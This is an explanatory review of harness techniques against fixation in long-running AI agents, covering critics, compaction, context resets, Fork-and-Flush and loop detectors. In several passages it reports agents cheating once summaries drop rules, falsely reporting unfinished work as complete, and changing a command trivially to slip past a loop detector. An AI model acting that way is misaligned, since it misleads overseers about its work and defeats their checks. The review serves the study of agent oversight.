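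Giving the reviewer a fresh context has a smaller measured effect. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) compared a model reviewing its work in the session that produced it with the same model reviewing it in a fresh session. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) summarises the result as an F1 score, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors found. The fresh session scored 28.6% and the original session 24.6%. Reviewing twice in the original session did not help, and additional rounds of fresh review did not improve on one. Both scores are low, and they measure finding errors in finished work, not steering a run. The reviewer in the CRUX study also had a fresh context, but its rejections did not get the agents to change direction.

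Opera's self-critique needs another explanation, because its critic reads much of the same history as the agent. Mei and colleagues credit the timing of the reviews, the specific form of the notes and the follow-up, which help a model use knowledge it already has. The filters and audits probably matter too, since they blocked about two thirds of the self-critic's proposed notes. Kimi K3 had no such checks when it advised itself on MuSiQue and lost 8.4 points, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

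The evidence best supports using a critic with better judgement than the agent. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) compared a model reviewing its own answers with a reviewer from another model family. Self-review caught the most errors but also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. Self-review took 6.6 rejections to produce one useful repair, while the other reviewer took 2.3 and produced the only significant gain. Self-review did little damage only because the model kept its answer after 15 of the 18 false rejections, and an agent that follows its critic more readily would not have that protection. The result does not show that the difference in family caused the gain. The paper's title attributes better-targeted rejections to the reviewer's capability, so a stronger model from the same family might do as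 well.

Critics should help most when they bring in new information from outside the models, because models revise well when feedback is reliable. Of these critics, only Anthropic's evaluator gathers such information, and nobody has compared it with a generator that operates the application itself.

Most critics also haven't been compared with alternatives that use the same amount of compute. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that their self-critique runs used more compute than the runs without a critic. For an agent, the equivalent of the majority vote in Huang and colleagues' tests would be several independent attempts with a rule for choosing among them. A fair test would give the same compute to an agent with a critic, to independent attempts, and to a single agent that receives a fixed reminder whenever the critic would have commented. None of these critic studies ran that test.

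## Summaries and fresh contexts

A critic adds text to a running agent's context, and a harness can also remove text from it. The harness has to do this when a run outgrows the context window, but some developers also choose to do it, hoping the agent will stop following its old reasoning once it can no longer read it. However, the agent's earlier decisions can remain in a summary, a note to the next session, or the files it has written.

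### Compaction, context reset and clean restart

Suppose the garden's agent is nine hours into its 24-hour run and has almost filled its context window. The context contains the garden's instructions, including a rule against training on the validation photographs. It also contains the logs of thirty training runs at different learning rates, the best of which scored 84.6%, and the log of a ten-minute trial of a pretrained network, which reached 76%. After that trial, the agent concluded that pretrained networks do not suit leaves. The workspace contains the training script, the saved classifiers and a list of wrong labels that the agent has corrected.

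In compaction, the harness asks the model to summarise the run, replaces the older history with the summary and continues the session. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that harnesses usually do this when the context reaches 90 to 95% of the window. The garden's agent might continue from a summary that records the 84.6%, the conclusion about pretrained networks and a plan to try a smaller learning rate. The summary would leave out the logs and might also leave out the rule about validation photographs.

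In a context reset, the harness ends the session and starts a new one in the same workspace, with the original instructions and usually a handoff note. The new session still has the script, the classifiers and the corrected labels. It has the result of the pretrained trial only if the note or a log file records it.

In a clean restart, the harness also clears the workspace. The agent starts again from the 60,000 photographs with 15 hours left. This removes the learning-rate plan but also the corrected labels, and the agent may make the same early choices again. The harness can store the old classifier elsewhere and submit it if the new attempt scores lower, so a clean restart need not lower the final result.

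| | Detailed history | The agent's conclusions | Workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | Recent turns at most | Kept if the summary includes them | Kept |
| Context reset | Discarded | Kept if the handoff note or a file includes them | Kept |
| Clean restart | Discarded | Discarded | Discarded |

Compaction can be close to a context reset with a handoff note. In OpenCode, the harness that Salle and colleagues used, compaction discarded the whole history, including the task prompt, and the model continued from the summary and an instruction to carry on. A difference in results between the two methods may therefore come from what the summary or note contains and who wrote it.

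A milder option is to clear only the results of old tool calls. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide published by Anthropic, describes a harness that replaces old results, such as the contents of a file, with short placeholders and keeps the calls and the agent's reasoning. The agent can repeat a call if it needs the result again. Clearing results frees a lot of space. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho et al., 2026) reports that tool results took up 56% of the context in runs of GLM 5.1 on command-line tasks. But the reasoning behind the current approach stays in the context, so there is little reason to expect this method to end a fixation.

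### What a handoff note must contain

A new session can read the files, so the note mainly has to supply what they do not show. VG and PS (2026), in *Bud ContextCompact 2.0*, describe the summaries that their company's agent platform writes. Each one covers the goal, facts and identifiers, finished work, pending work, the current activity and the next step. A program then deletes any file paths, error lines and numbers in the summary that do not appear in the original history. This check would not catch a wrong conclusion drawn from a real number.

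*AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a coding agent to write better summaries and to use them. A stronger model monitored the agent and replaced faulty outputs before the harness executed them. Of the 1,052 corrected runs, 53% were for teaching the agent what to write in a summary, 24% when to compact, and 23% how to continue afterwards. In one type of fault, the summary left out the file that needed editing. In another, the agent repeated a search whose result was already in the summary, and the stronger model redirected it to the planned edit.

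Those corrections make the agent stick to its plan, which is right once it has found the cause of a bug, but a stuck agent needs to reconsider its plan. A note that gives the garden's best score, the location of the script and "try a smaller learning rate" as the next step meets all of these requirements, yet it sends the new session back to the old plan. The new session is also less likely to notice the problem, because the thirty logs with their nearly flat scores are no longer in its context. Nguyen and colleagues describe a related danger, in which a model given a mostly correct summary assumes that it has all the information and doesn't go back to the files. When each summary is based on the previous one, later summaries also lack whatever an earlier one left out.

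Summaries are especially likely to lose rules. Salle and colleagues tested this on ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The task prompt contains three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. The first summary dropped an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summarisation prompt included an instruction to keep constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. Agents began cheating before the first summary, so the missing rules did not explain when the cheating started.

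The same researchers examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An instruction meant to prevent fixation, such as comparing three approaches before choosing one, is about how to work. A harness that relies on one should probably reinsert it after every compaction, which adds almost no overhead.

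A safer note would probably mark explanations as untested and describe failed commands without quoting them. It could also list untried approaches. These are inferences from separate findings, and none of the studies here compares such a note with an ordinary one.

### Context anxiety in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic adopted context resets to deal with a different problem, which it calls "context anxiety". Some of its models began to wrap up their work too early as they approached what they took to be their context limit. This is a form of early stopping and has little to do with fixation.

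Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the behaviour so strongly that compaction alone did not give good results on long tasks. According to Anthropic, the behaviour can persist because the same agent continues from a shortened history, without a clean slate. An agent that is already wrapping up might also carry that intention into its summary, though Anthropic does not discuss this.

The company therefore built its harness for long coding tasks around resets. One agent split the specification into a list of tasks. A coding agent then implemented one feature at a time and left files describing the state of the work and the next steps for the following session. The resets solved the problem, but they made the harness slower and more complicated and used more tokens.

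Even without help from the harness, Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early. Anthropic dropped context resets from its next harness and ran each agent in one continuous session with automatic compaction. The company concluded that every part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model cannot do, and that these assumptions go out of date as models improve.

This is an engineer's account that covers models only up to Opus 4.6 and gives no measurements comparing runs with and without resets. It also doesn't show that early stopping in general has disappeared. In the CRUX study, an agent running the later Opus 4.8 stopped early, although nothing suggests that a nearly full context was the reason.

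### What compaction costs, and when it helps

In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) used ten MLE-bench tasks to test whether compaction badly damages long runs, which would be a good reason to avoid it whatever its effect on fixation. An agent running the open model GLM 5.2 worked on each task for 24 hours in a single session, either with the model's full window of a million tokens or with the context compacted whenever it reached 64,000 tokens.

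The capped agent went through 381 compactions in 40 runs, between 3 and 63 per run. Each one cut the context from about 65,000 tokens to 16,000. The capped agent won a medal in 50.0% of runs, compared with 57.5% for the uncapped one, and on average it beat 73.5% of the human entries, compared with 77.1%. The confidence intervals overlap widely (35% to 65% and 42% to 72% for the medals), so the results are consistent with either a moderate loss or no loss. Repeated compaction did not stop the agent from making progress, though. The 20 capped runs that won a medal went through an average of 3.25 compactions before their first medal-winning submission.

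Salle and colleagues found even less effect in the strongest models they tested. They varied the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens on three benchmarks, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce published research, GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. No compaction method beat an ordinary summary by the agent's own model, and saving the full history to a file for the agent to consult did not help either. Having a smaller model write the summaries lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43 but made no clear difference for Opus 4.6.

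They attribute the small losses to the benchmarks. The goal never changes, no user adds instructions, and the agent's progress is saved on disk, so it can recover most of what a summary leaves out by rereading its files. MLE-bench has the same features. The results therefore transfer poorly to work in which a user keeps adding requirements in conversation. The experiments are also small, with two runs per setting on a handful of tasks.

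Compaction raises scores in some settings, mostly for weaker models. VG and PS ran Qwen3.8-27B on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified with a window of about 49,000 tokens. Compaction raised the share of problems solved from 41% to 53% in long sessions and changed almost nothing in short sessions, where it rarely or never ran. The model usually ran out of space during a long stretch of reasoning, rather than because the history was too long, and a shorter history gave it room to finish. The gain disappeared when each session was limited to 45 minutes, because writing one summary took a median of 161 seconds. This is the vendor's own study, and the result is only just significant (p = 0.043).

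The timing of compaction also matters. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-Coder-30B on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 30.4% of problems with its full history and 28.8% when the harness compacted at 16,000 tokens regardless of the state of the work. Training on the corrected runs taught it to compact at the end of a stage, for example once it had located a bug, and it then solved 32.2%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 39.6%, but it trained coding and compaction together, so compaction accounts for only part of the gain. The researchers confirmed that compaction contributed by disabling the trained model's compaction calls, which lowered its score.

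Nguyen and colleagues replace summaries with a rule that keeps short tool results word for word, drops long ones, and shortens each tool call and passage of reasoning. Each compaction discards the excerpts from the previous one, so no text is compressed twice. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, with a limit of 16,000 tokens, Kimi K2.6 solved 61.4% of tasks this way and 55.5% with the harness's usual summaries. With no limit it solved 59.2%, and the difference from 61.4% is within the variation between runs. After two compactions, a stuck agent has no direct record that it tried something and failed, a risk that has not been examined.

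All of these experiments measured task completion. An agent can finish more tasks because it has more room to reason or pays less attention to stale text, without being any more likely to abandon a failing approach.

### Idea basins

In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research studied that willingness directly. They started eight agents on the same programming-contest problem with the same model and the same empty workspace. Each agent repeatedly submitted a program, received a score and tried to improve it, while the harness periodically compacted its history. The agents levelled off with best scores ranging from 68.3 to 100.0, and large amounts of additional compute did not close the gaps.

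To see whether the agents were refining different ideas, the researchers built a map of the submitted programs:

1. They took up to 51 submissions from each run, evenly spaced over time.
2. A language model rewrote each program as a description of its method, which removed similarities in coding style.
3. The same model compared the descriptions in threes and judged which were closer in approach.
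4. An algorithm placed the programs on a two-dimensional map so that distances matched these judgements as well as possible.

On average over five tasks, the map agreed with 85% of the judgements the researchers had held back for checking, compared with 50% expected by chance. Most runs stayed within one small region, which Cai and colleagues call an idea basin. On another contest problem, the two highest-scoring runs shared one basin and all the others ended up in a second.

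The basins show that agents settled early and stayed in the same basin after compaction. An agent already in the best basin should stay there, so the basins alone are not evidence of fixation. That evidence comes from combining the map with the scores, which shows that agents in poor basins kept refining their solutions although other runs found better ones. The map also depends on a single model's judgement of similarity. On job-shop scheduling, one of the five tasks, the basins overlapped so much that the researchers drew no conclusions from them.

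### The Fork-and-Flush algorithm

Cai and colleagues then tried to move agents out of their basins. Flushing is a context reset without a written handoff. Forking copies the agent into several parallel branches. The method combines the two on a fixed schedule:

1. Four agents start from empty workspaces. Each spends about 6% of the total budget, and the harness keeps the one with the highest score.
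2. This leader works alone until the run has used 33% of the budget.
3. The harness makes four copies of the leader's workspace and starts a new agent with an empty context in each. Each again spends about 6% of the budget, and the best becomes the new leader.
4. The leader works alone until 66% of the budget is gone. The harness repeats step 3, and the last leader spends what remains.

The final result is the best score any agent reached. The three rounds of branches use about 72% of the budget, so the surviving line of work receives only about 46% of the total. A single run spends the whole budget on one line of work, while taking the best of four independent runs gives each run 25%.

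The branches must work out from the files what the previous agent was doing, though the harness does give them the best score so far and the location of the program that achieved it, so that they don't overwrite it. In the later rounds, two of the four branches were also told to choose a fundamentally different approach, even if the score fell at first. Branches with this instruction won 81 of 178 rounds (46%), which is not measurably different from the 50% expected if it had no effect. This is weak evidence against such instructions in general, because each branch had only 6% of the budget, and a new approach that starts badly can easily lose in such a short round.

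The researchers first tried starting a round whenever a run stopped improving, but this rarely worked. In 15 of 25 runs, the budget ran out before the rule took effect, partly because each tiny improvement restarted the wait. The method is meant to help agents that keep making small gains on a poor approach, so the researchers switched to starting rounds at fixed times.

### Results on 13 tasks

The 13 tasks included packing shapes into a rectangle, scheduling jobs, finding the source of groundwater pollution from well readings, and training a very small image classifier. The median run time ranged from 5 to 107 hours depending on the task, and a single run cost about $60 to $1,000 in model use. All three methods had the same budget on each task. The agents used GPT-5.6-terra on eleven tasks and GPT-5.5 on the other two.

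Because the tasks use different scales, Cai and colleagues converted each score to a number between 0, the worst run on that task, and 1, the best:

normalised score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The table gives mean scores for five of the tasks and the normalised average for all 13.

| Task | Single run | Best of four runs | Fork-and-Flush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing shapes | 88.6 | 90.7 | 94.4 |
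| Contest problem AHC014 | 23.7 | 20.7 | 57.5 |
| Ordering 1,000 elements | 24.6 | 26.2 | 49.5 |
| Placing relay hubs | 72.6 | 72.7 | 72.8 |
| Breaking a cipher, instances solved of 200 | 155.3 | 141.1 | 144.6 |
| Normalised average, 13 tasks | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Fork-and-Flush had the highest mean on 12 of the 13 tasks, and its results usually varied less between runs. The size of the gain is harder to judge because normalisation stretches large and small differences to the same scale. The score at least doubled on AHC014 and the ordering task, but rose by a fifth of a point on the hub task. Each mean also rests on about five runs, and the AHC014 runs had a standard deviation of 29 around a mean of 57.

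The method did worse than a single run only on the cipher task. Scores on that task rise with the share of the budget that one line of work receives, which suggests that long, uninterrupted work helps there. This is a guess, because it rests on one task and a few runs.

The researchers also tested each half of the method alone on 11 of the tasks. In one version, a single agent had its context emptied at the scheduled times. In the other, four branches competed as usual but kept the leader's context.

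| Task | Single run | Fresh context only | Parallel branches only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing shapes | 88.6 | 85.9 | 90.7 | 94.4 |
| AHC014 | 23.7 | 23.0 | 24.6 | 57.5 |
| Ordering 1,000 elements | 24.6 | 40.7 | 30.1 | 49.5 |
| Contest problem p150 | 123.5 | 160.8 | 128.6 | 129.7 |
| Normalised average, 11 tasks | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

A fresh context alone gave mixed results. It scored below the single run on five of the 11 tasks, but beat the full method by 31 points on p150. A new session may find a better idea or a worse one, so running several lets the harness keep the best instead of having to continue with whatever a single session finds. Branches that inherit the leader's context give the harness less variety to choose from.

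The map of one run on the packing task shows an escape after the second reset. One of the four new agents moved to a different basin with its first submission, a step 43 times as long as the typical step within a single run. That run finished at 93.9, while the typical single run finished at 84.6. The other three agents also started with empty contexts but stayed near their starting point. They inherited only the workspace and a short notice about the best program so far, and that was enough to keep them there.

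The method depends on choosing the right branch, so it needs a reliable score. Cai and colleagues picked tasks whose grading program always gives the same score to the same submission, and on the sphere-packing task they told agents to fix their random seeds for this reason. The garden's validation score is noisier, so if four branches are equally good, the harness will keep whichever happened to score highest. A task like writing a research paper may have no score at all, and the AI reviewers in the CRUX study disagreed too much to replace one.

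Experiments by Brilliantov and colleagues show how much worse results can be when a harness chooses unreliably among solutions. On 29 MLE-bench tasks, they compared one 24-hour session with independent sessions of up to six hours, each starting from nothing. The best solutions by hidden-test score beat 71.0% of human entries on average for the independent sessions and 71.2% for the long session. When the harness chose by validation score, these figures fell to 64.2% and 69.3%. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the independent sessions' scores were not comparable because each session made its own validation set. Fork-and-Flush avoids this problem because one grader scores every branch.

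A chain of sessions, each improving on the last documented solution, did no better. It reached 64.7% with selection by validation score and 66.9% even with perfect selection, so periodic fresh contexts without competition between branches did not help a strong model on these tasks. For the weaker Gemma 4 31B, independent sessions beat the long session by four points on this measure, although they won fewer medals. This is consistent with Anthropic's experience that fresh contexts help less as models improve.

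Cai and colleagues expect their method to stay useful because parallel runs differ most on tasks near the limit of a model's ability. To test this, they gave three small models logic puzzles of increasing size. Runs of the same model had similar results when a puzzle was very easy or far too hard for it, and varied most when the model achieved about half of what a strong conventional solver could. If this holds for long research tasks, branching would be wasted on work the agent already does reliably.

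### Inheriting a failed workspace

The three agents that kept the same approach after a reset suggest that files can keep an agent fixated as effectively as a conversation can. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how agents perform when they inherit another agent's failed work. They collected 198 workspaces in which an earlier agent had declared a coding or command-line task complete although the hidden tests still failed. A new agent then received the original request and the workspace, with no note, no record of the earlier run and no sign that anything was wrong.

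Li and colleagues ran five recent models on the same tasks from these workspaces and from a clean start. Starting from the workspaces lowered the share of solved tasks by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on DeepSWE, a set of long coding tasks, and by 20.6 to 34.9 points on Terminal-Bench. Gemini-3.8-Flash, for example, solved 72.2% of the DeepSWE tasks from a clean start and 20.0% from an inherited workspace. The models did worse even though the typical DeepSWE workspace already passed 98.4% of the tests.

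The researchers call the cause acceptance bias. The agents treated the inherited work as the definition of what was left to do and did not check it against the request. In 58.9% to 88.2% of the failed DeepSWE runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start, although the same agents passed most of those tests from a clean start. Agents that inherited a workspace often opened the files that the earlier agent had wrongly left alone, but they changed them in only 6.7% to 15.0% of runs, compared with 40.5% to 47.9% of runs from a clean start. No agent discarded the inherited changes and started over, though all of them could have.

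In one case, the inherited code for encrypting backups failed 11 tests. Gemini-3.8-Flash read the changes and ran the project's own tests, which all passed. It submitted after 43 steps without editing a file and reported that it had implemented the requested package. The same model had passed all 11 tests when it worked from a clean start.

GPT-6-Sol identified the fault in the inherited code and tried to repair it in 11 of the 30 failed runs that the researchers examined, while three of the other models did this in at most two of 30. Its score still fell by 32.0 points on DeepSWE, so noticing the fault recovered only part of the loss.

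These losses probably overstate the danger of an ordinary context reset, because the researchers selected workspaces that looked finished but were not, and the new agent did not know this. After a reset in the garden's run, the agent would usually see a score of 84.6% and know it had to improve it. Telling the agent about the failure does not fully solve the problem either. Li and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, Recovery-Bench, in which agents that took over from failed attempts could do worse when given more information about the attempt.

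An honest handoff note about the flat scores would remove one source of fixation for the garden's agent, but the new session would still start with a working script built around one network and thirty sets of saved results from it. A harness can weaken that influence by moving the old script out of the working folder and keeping the corrected labels, though none of these studies tested such a partial clearing. A clean restart removes everything, so it makes sense only if a new attempt is likely enough to do better in the remaining time.

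## Loop detectors, stall counters and forced replanning

Fork-and-Flush empties the context at fixed times, whether or not the agent is stuck. A harness can instead monitor the run and intervene only when the agent seems stuck. This requires a test for whether the agent is stuck, usually called a loop detector, and a response, which may be a warning, a new plan, a return to an earlier state or the end of the run. Cai and colleagues tried such a test first and abandoned it, but other systems rely on one. The tests in these systems differ mainly in what they compare.

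### What the tests compare

The simplest loop detector fires when an agent calls the same tool with the same arguments several times in a row, for example by rerunning a training command that has just crashed. It takes only a few lines of code, but changing one character of the command resets the count.

A test can also compare errors. The harness reduces each failure to a signature, such as the type and number of errors, and counts how often the signature recurs. If the agent edits its script before every run and the GPU runs out of memory each time, the signature stays the same even though the calls differ.

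Some agents alternate between two failing actions. The garden's agent might train on 256 photographs at a time and run out of memory, switch to 16 and find it too slow, then go back to 256. No two consecutive calls match, so to detect the loop the harness has to compare each action with the one two steps earlier.

Actions that are similar but not identical need a looser comparison. The harness can strip out irrelevant details, such as timestamps and process numbers, or it can use a trained classifier. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read an agent's last few actions and the reasoning behind them, and to estimate the probability that the agent is stuck. They trained it on stretches of earlier runs that a stronger model had labelled as stuck or not. When the estimate passes a threshold, a stronger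 and more expensive model takes the next step. The classifier's input doesn't include the screen, so it has to infer a lack of progress from the agent's actions and reasoning.

A test of progress tracks something that ought to change, such as the best validation score. It might fire when the best score has risen by less than half a point over ten training runs. Of the tests so far, this one has the best chance of catching the garden's agent as it tunes the learning rate, because the agent's commands neither repeat nor fail. But someone has to choose the margin by which the score must rise to count as progress. With a margin of zero, a rise from 84.5% to 84.6% resets the count of runs.

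Finally, the harness can prompt a model to judge whether the agent is making progress. This works without a score, and the check may detect that thirty different runs all test one idea. However, each check requires an extra model call and depends on the kind of judgement that proved unreliable when models reviewed their own answers.

### Magentic-One

Microsoft's *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) combined a model's judgement with a counter, and many later designs resemble it. The system handles open-ended tasks that involve the web, files and code. A language model called the Orchestrator directs four workers, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it. It works in two nested loops:

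1. In the outer loop, the Orchestrator writes a task ledger. This lists the facts given in the request, the facts to look up, the facts to work out and some educated guesses. The Orchestrator then writes a plan.
2. At each step of the inner loop, it fills in a progress ledger by answering five questions: whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which worker should act next, and what that worker should do.
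3. If the team is repeating itself or not making progress, the harness adds one to a stall counter.
4. While the counter is at two or below, the work continues. When it goes above two, the Orchestrator leaves the inner loop, considers what went wrong and what it has learned, rewrites the task ledger and the plan, and starts the inner loop again.

In Microsoft's released code, a step that makes progress lowers the stall counter by one rather than clearing it, so a team that mostly stalls will still reach the threshold. Replanning also clears the workers' contexts, so it acts as a context reset with the new ledger as the handoff note.

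Fourney and colleagues tested the ledgers on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. When they replaced the Orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose which worker should act next, performance fell by 31%. The simpler version had no plan, progress tracking, loop detection or explicit instructions to the workers, so the test can't show how much of the drop came from losing the stall counter. Their error analysis gives some reason to doubt that the counter worked well, because the most common problem in the full system was that agents persisted with actions that had already failed, even though the counter was running.

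### Rules in working systems

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, detects loops by checking recent actions and results against several fixed patterns. The check uses no model, and a match stops the agent. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first warns the agent and ends the run only if the loop continues.

*LocalLSTC* (Li, Paik and Sui, 2026) describes a harness for agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. The agent always works under a stated subgoal, and after each step the harness compares screenshots to see whether anything changed. *RegoMender* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs faulty access policies written in the Rego language. After every change, the standard Rego tools check the policy and run its tests, which gives the harness a reliable list of errors.

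| System | When the detector fires | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | The same action with the same result four times; the same action with a tool error three times; the same message three times with no action between; two actions alternating for six steps | The agent stops |
| Harness of Fan and colleagues | Five consecutive calls with the same tool and identical arguments | One reminder per streak |
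| | Eight such calls, all failing | The run ends |
| LocalLSTC | Three steps without a visible change under one subgoal | Feedback to the agent; three stalls in a row end the task |
| | The same mouse or keyboard command for a third time in a row, or a repeated pair of command and result | The harness blocks the action and counts a stall |
| RegoMender | The same type and number of errors for five rounds | The harness restores the code from before the stall and asks for a new diagnosis |

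RegoMender also stops after 30 rounds, regardless of the errors. LocalLSTC limits repeated pairs to three for commands and five for mouse and keyboard actions.

Suppose the garden's agent uses Fan and colleagues' counter rule and its training command runs out of memory.

| Call | What the agent does | Result | Streak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Trains on 256 photographs at a time | Out of memory | 1, 2 |
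| 3 | Opens the training script | Text of the script | 1 |
| 4–7 | Trains on 256 photographs at a time | Out of memory | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 8 | The same | Out of memory | 5 |
| 9 | Trains on 255 photographs at a time | Out of memory | 1 |

The reminder arrived after call 8, the seventh failure. It told the agent that it had made this call five times with the same arguments, that repeating it would not work, and that it should read the error and then try a different command, look at more context or reconsider its plan. If the agent had sent the same command three more times, the harness would have ended the run at call 11. Instead, the agent changed 256 to 255, which satisfied the rule without fixing the problem, and the streak restarted at one.

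OpenHands would have stopped this agent at call 7, provided the crash printed the same text every time. Out-of-memory messages often include the amount of free memory, and a change in that number might make the results count as different. A signature like RegoMender's would have excluded both the number and the visit to the script. Its count would have reached five at call 6, and switching to 255 photographs would not have reset it.

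The reminder leaves the agent to choose a new approach, and Gumaan's experiment with a "do not repeat" instruction gives little reason to think the warning alone reduces repetition.

### False alarms and misses

Repeating a call is often right. If one pass over the 60,000 photographs takes an hour, the garden's agent may check the training log every ten minutes with the same command. After the fifth check, the harness of Fan and colleagues warns the agent that it already has this result and should move on. The warning is wrong if the log has grown since the last check. The run continues, because the calls succeed and the harness ends runs only for repeated failures. OpenHands compares results as well as calls, so a growing log would not trigger it, but four checks during a slow stretch with no new lines would stop the agent.

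LocalLSTC avoids part of this problem by giving the agent a separate action for waiting and by leaving command-line steps out of the count of unchanged screens, since a command can make progress that doesn't appear in a screenshot. Its harness applies a cruder rule to mouse and keyboard actions, skipping the third identical command in a row whatever the first two achieved. This would block the third keypress of an agent that pages through a document with one keypress per step, though the agent can avoid the block by putting several keypresses into one step.

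Error signatures can change without the agent making progress. RegoMender treats any change in the type or number of errors as progress, so its counter resets even when the errors rise from three to four. This is reasonable because in 698 of the 1,159 faulty policies that Zhang and colleagues collected, fixing the initial error exposed a different one. But an agent that breaks something new every few rounds will never trigger a rollback.

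The most serious misses occur when an agent keeps trying new variants of the same bad idea. In the garden example, thirty learning rates produce thirty different commands, thirty different scores and no errors, so no rule in the table flags the run. Agents in Fei and colleagues' runs often stayed within a narrow set of hypotheses, which can happen without a single repeated call. Wei and colleagues also describe runs in which a computer-using agent opens the wrong page or picks the wrong setting and then continues sensibly from there. Many of the failed runs they examined were long and repetitive, and one small model's failures took 2.8 times as many steps as its successes. But a sizable share of the failed runs ended with the agent declaring the task done. They therefore added a second classifier that detects when the agent seems to have finished a meaningful part of the task. A stronger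 model then checks the screen against the original request.

Lower thresholds catch loops sooner but interrupt more agents that were working properly. The designers chose most of these numbers from experience. Zhang and colleagues, for example, based both the five rounds and the limit of 30 on their experience with repairs. Whether abandoning the approach after a detector fires improves the agent's chances is a separate question.

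### How much the rules contribute

Developers usually treat loop detection as a safety feature and leave it on in every experiment. Fan and colleagues compared 176 combinations of model, benchmark and harness settings, but their detector ran identically in all of them, so the study can't show whether it helped.

Li and colleagues tested LocalLSTC with and without its rules for stalls and loops. On OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, the system used the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and solved 47.6% of tasks with the rules and 45.1% without them. The average task took 390 seconds with the rules and 517 without, probably because stuck runs continued for longer. The difference in tasks solved is weak evidence that the rules help, because the version without them ran only once, and the full system's score had a standard deviation of 3.4 points when it ran twice with a limit of 50 steps.

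Another result in the same paper suggests that the true gain is smaller than 2.5 points. The full system stalled or repeated itself in only 4.5% of tasks, or about 17, and scored 34.3% on those. These tasks contributed about 1.5 points to the total:

0.045 × 34.3 ≈ 1.5

Losing all of them would explain only part of the 2.5-point drop. The rest is probably chance, unless the version without the rules also handled other events differently, such as a rejected attempt to finish. The time saved may be the more dependable benefit.

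RegoMender has the strongest result. It repaired 77.9% of the policies with rollback and 66.4% without, averaged over three runs, a difference of about 133 policies. This comparison measures the effect of rollback at a single threshold. The conditions also suited rollback unusually well. The Rego tools report errors exactly, the broken policy is a single file that the harness can restore instantly, and a model writes a new diagnosis after each rollback, using the reports from the failed attempts. The garden's harness could restore an old training script as easily, but it could not recover the GPU hours already used.

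Magentic-One leaves the files as they are when it replans, while RegoMender restores the code. If a harness only rewrites the plan, the agent's failed work stays in place and can keep it on the old approach, as SWE-Residual showed for agents that inherited a workspace.

### Revising the goal instead of the next action

With most of these responses, the agent learns that it is stuck but not which part of its plan is at fault. To address this, the harness in *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the agent's goals in a stack, with the original task at the bottom and the current goal at the top. Each goal serves the one below it. The harness can push a new goal, remove a finished one, or backtrack, which removes the current goal and returns to its parent.

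The loop adds two kinds of model call to an ordinary ReAct agent:

- Verification runs when a goal becomes active, after a failure, and after an important change in the environment. The model judges whether the goal still serves the original task and whether the agent can pursue it now. If a goal is sensible but blocked, the harness pushes the missing step on top of it. If the goal no longer serves the task, the harness backtracks.
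- Diagnosis runs after two consecutive failures on the same goal. The model must choose one of four causes, and each has a fixed consequence. For a missing step, the harness pushes that step as a new goal. For a temporary fault, the agent retries, up to eight times per goal. For a badly chosen goal or a dead end, the harness backtracks.

The harness rejects vague proposals such as "explore". It also limits the depth of the stack and the number of pushes and backtracks per goal, so replanning can't go on indefinitely. Backtracking changes only the plan and doesn't undo anything the agent has already done.

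In one test, an agent had to settle a shared dinner bill through a simulated payment app. Its first request failed because it had not logged in. The plain ReAct agent then moved between unauthorised requests, login attempts in the wrong format and searches of the documentation until it ran out of steps. A detector that looks for identical calls could easily miss this, because the agent kept changing its actions. With the Verify-Backtrack Loop, the first failure triggered a verification, the model identified the missing login, and the harness added logging in as a goal. The agent logged in and completed the payments.

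The next table gives the percentage of tasks solved with the loop, with ReAct, and with ReflAct, which has the agent reflect on its current state and goal before every action. AppWorld tasks use simulated phone apps, and ScienceWorld tasks are simulated school experiments.

| Model | Method | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | ReAct | 17.3 | 8.6 | 81.3 | 33.2 |
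| | ReflAct | 22.6 | 13.2 | 86.6 | 37.0 |
| | Verify-Backtrack | 35.7 | 30.7 | 87.3 | 47.4 |
| GPT-4o | ReAct | 48.8 | 30.2 | 85.1 | 50.7 |
| | ReflAct | 47.6 | 28.5 | 93.3 | 51.7 |
| | Verify-Backtrack | 50.0 | 31.7 | 94.8 | 57.3 |
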